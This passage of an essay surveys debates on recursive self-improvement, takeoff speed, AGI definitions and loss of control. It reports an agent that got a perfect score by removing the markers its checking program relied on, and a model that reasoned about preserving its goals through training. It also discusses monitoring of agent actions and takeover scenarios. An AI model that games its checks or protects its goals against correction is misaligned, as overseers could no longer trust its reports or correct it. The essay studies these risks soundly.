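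Anthropic's figures do not settle the question either. A speedup of less than twofold in August 2026 shows the effect of adding AI to a human research staff, but it does not show how much faster the next model will make the work, which is what r and k concern. Estimating that would require a laboratory to publish comparable speedups for several generations of models, along with the number of chips it used for each.

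### The human-level stage

Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human level quickly. AI has so far passed that level on some tasks but not others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with very uneven results. GPT-5 was strong in areas that depend on knowledge and very weak at storing new long-term memories.

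Yudkowsky had expected uneven strengths like these. The unevenness gives people some time to react, because such a machine becomes useful and visible well before it can do everything.

That time may be short, however. Anthropic reports that the length of software task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. If the newer trend continued from there, AI would reach a 40-hour week's work about 7 months later and a 2,000-hour year's work in about two and a half years. These figures usually refer to tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, and a year-long research project may also need skills that no software test measures.

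As Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out, the largest speedups come when little human work remains. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share that Claude leads differs somewhat from the share in this calculation, because people still supervise that work and Claude helps with most of the rest. But the share Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in about half a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

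Other measures suggest that this point is not imminent everywhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of over sixty AI research and development tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it, so that outsiders could follow the trend. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimated about a 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing a threshold by late 2027.

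### One leader or many

No laboratory has kept a long lead in the models it offers to the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, estimated that the best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run and modify, were about three months behind the best closed models.

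This looks much more like Hanson's scenario than Yudkowsky's. The leading models share a basic architecture, so a method that works in one laboratory will probably work in another. But the rankings cover only released models, and laboratories use new ones internally first. The rankings also date from a period when people still directed the research. If ability began to double every month, a three-month lead would make the leader eight times as able as its rival.

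*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, considers the possibility that general ability will first appear in a group of specialized agents that pass work to one another, rather than in a single system. No agent in the group would be general alone. One might find documents, a second analyze the figures and a third write the report. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI" and proposes controlled markets that record the agents' transactions and track their reputations. Drexler had expected something similar from AI services. The paper adds a warning that a group may be able to do something its developers never tested for in any single agent.

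A group of agents can also belong to one owner. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They are separate processes, but many of them may be copies of the same model, with the same strengths and faults. Whether they count as one system or thousands depends on how well they coordinate and whether they share aims, so the number of agents doesn't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

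Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended the idea of a sudden takeoff by a single system in a June 2025 essay called *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from a later kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, not from language models. He thinks that once this AI does anything impressive, it may need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, and it may need surprisingly few chips. His main evidence, like Yudkowsky's in *AGI Ruin*, is the wide range of abilities that the human brain turned out to have.

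The close race among language models is weak evidence against this, because Byrnes is forecasting a different technology. His argument depends on two uncertain claims: that the new method will stay unimpressive until shortly before it becomes overwhelming, and that rivals won't be working on it at the same time. The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not how researchers will find one or whether useful but weaker versions will come first. Language models went through several years of weaker versions, while competitors caught up and companies spent heavily on each improvement.

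### Goals that last from one model to the next

In October 2026 Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI for deception and related behavior, reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

This is close to the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. But an agent with a fixed final goal should reason this way whenever it matters, and GLM-5.3 does so only occasionally. Its training data also probably includes many discussions of AI systems that protect their goals, so it might repeat the argument without having a lasting goal. A more capable model could have such a goal and leave it out of its written reasoning, and a similar test would then miss it.

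An AI system can also cause problems in later generations without planning to. In a further experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to reduce a common fault in which a model reports using a tool that it never ran. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. The agent need not have had any goal beyond the score, but a company that trained its next model on the results would pass the problem on.

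The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a similar worry, that under full recursive self-improvement rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. In a made-up example, a fault that affects one action in a million and becomes three times as common with each new generation would affect about 6 percent of actions after ten generations. If people halved it each time instead, it would almost disappear. The outcome depends on whether each generation of AI, and the people who supervise it, find faults faster than they create them.

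Anthropic already supervises its agents on a large scale by screening their actions before they take effect. Reuters reports that in August 2026 the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. These figures don't show how many harmful actions got through, or how many of the blocked ones were ordinary mistakes.

### From ability to power

Bostrom counted hacking among the six tasks that could turn intelligence into power. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in some of the world's most important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. People could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them. Such an ability could be useful to an AI that wanted to take over. But people directed this search in order to repair the flaws, and an attacker that breaks into a computer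 still has to avoid discovery and do something useful with its access.

Governments might also interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival's advantage became decisive, rather than let it gain permanent control of the world. The sabotage would perhaps start with hacking and eventually extend to attacks on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, the leader may suppress its rivals.

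The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see the project and reach it in time. They could easily find a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, but not the small project that Byrnes describes, so sabotage would offer the least protection against the sudden takeoff he fears. Even after a takeoff, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, a superintelligence might design a complete missile defense and still depend on a country's existing industry to build it.

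They also describe a gradual loss of control like Christiano's, and emphasize competition as the cause. Companies and armies that refuse to rely on AI lose to those that rely on it, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country undefended.

### The words divide

As people argued over these assumptions separately, they also began to use separate words for them. "AGI" increasingly came to mean breadth of ability. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. Its co-author Shane Legg had suggested the name AGI for Goertzel's book. The paper placed the language models of its time at the lowest level of general AI, "Emerging AGI", which is roughly equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" performs at least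 as well as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks.

A separate scale rates autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts on its own. A system can therefore rank high on ability and low on autonomy, a distinction that was hard to express with the early picture of a self-directed machine. *A Definition of AGI* leaves autonomy out of its score. The score weights ten areas equally, so a machine that cannot form lasting memories could still score 90 percent.

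Companies kept definitions of AGI that suited their plans. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare several in *Pathways to AGI*. Google defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents described an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that depends on prices and customers as well as on what the AI can do. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and would consider it achieved when employers would unknowingly hire AI for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

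The same system can count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applied several of them to the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on performance, not under those based on a full profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

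Writers concerned with loss of control increasingly used terms other than "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues say that AGI is too vague to guide policy, and recommend watching for expert hacking, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research instead. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and expect it to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. In their example, a laboratory runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to a million researchers. They consider a case where this makes overall progress only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks was also the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, so he used separate terms for a broadly capable machine and for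 the process that might cause people to lose control of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar choice in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main term is "superintelligence", meaning a machine that surpasses every person at almost every mental task. They describe modern AI as something companies grow rather than design, which is nearly the opposite of a seed AI whose programmers understand its parts. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable escapes and gains power well before it makes itself superintelligent, but the danger still comes from one system pursuing its own goals.

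The term "recursive self-improvement" now appears in ordinary news. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, says Anthropic's essay brought the idea to wide attention and deepened a split between people who want drastic action and people who think unrealistic fears will hold back useful AI. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

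The term has also reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work of developing better AI an AI may do. A ban only on AI that designs its successor without human help would not yet require any laboratory to change what it has reported doing, while a ban on any AI whose work helps to produce a better AI would outlaw the way Anthropic already writes most of its code.
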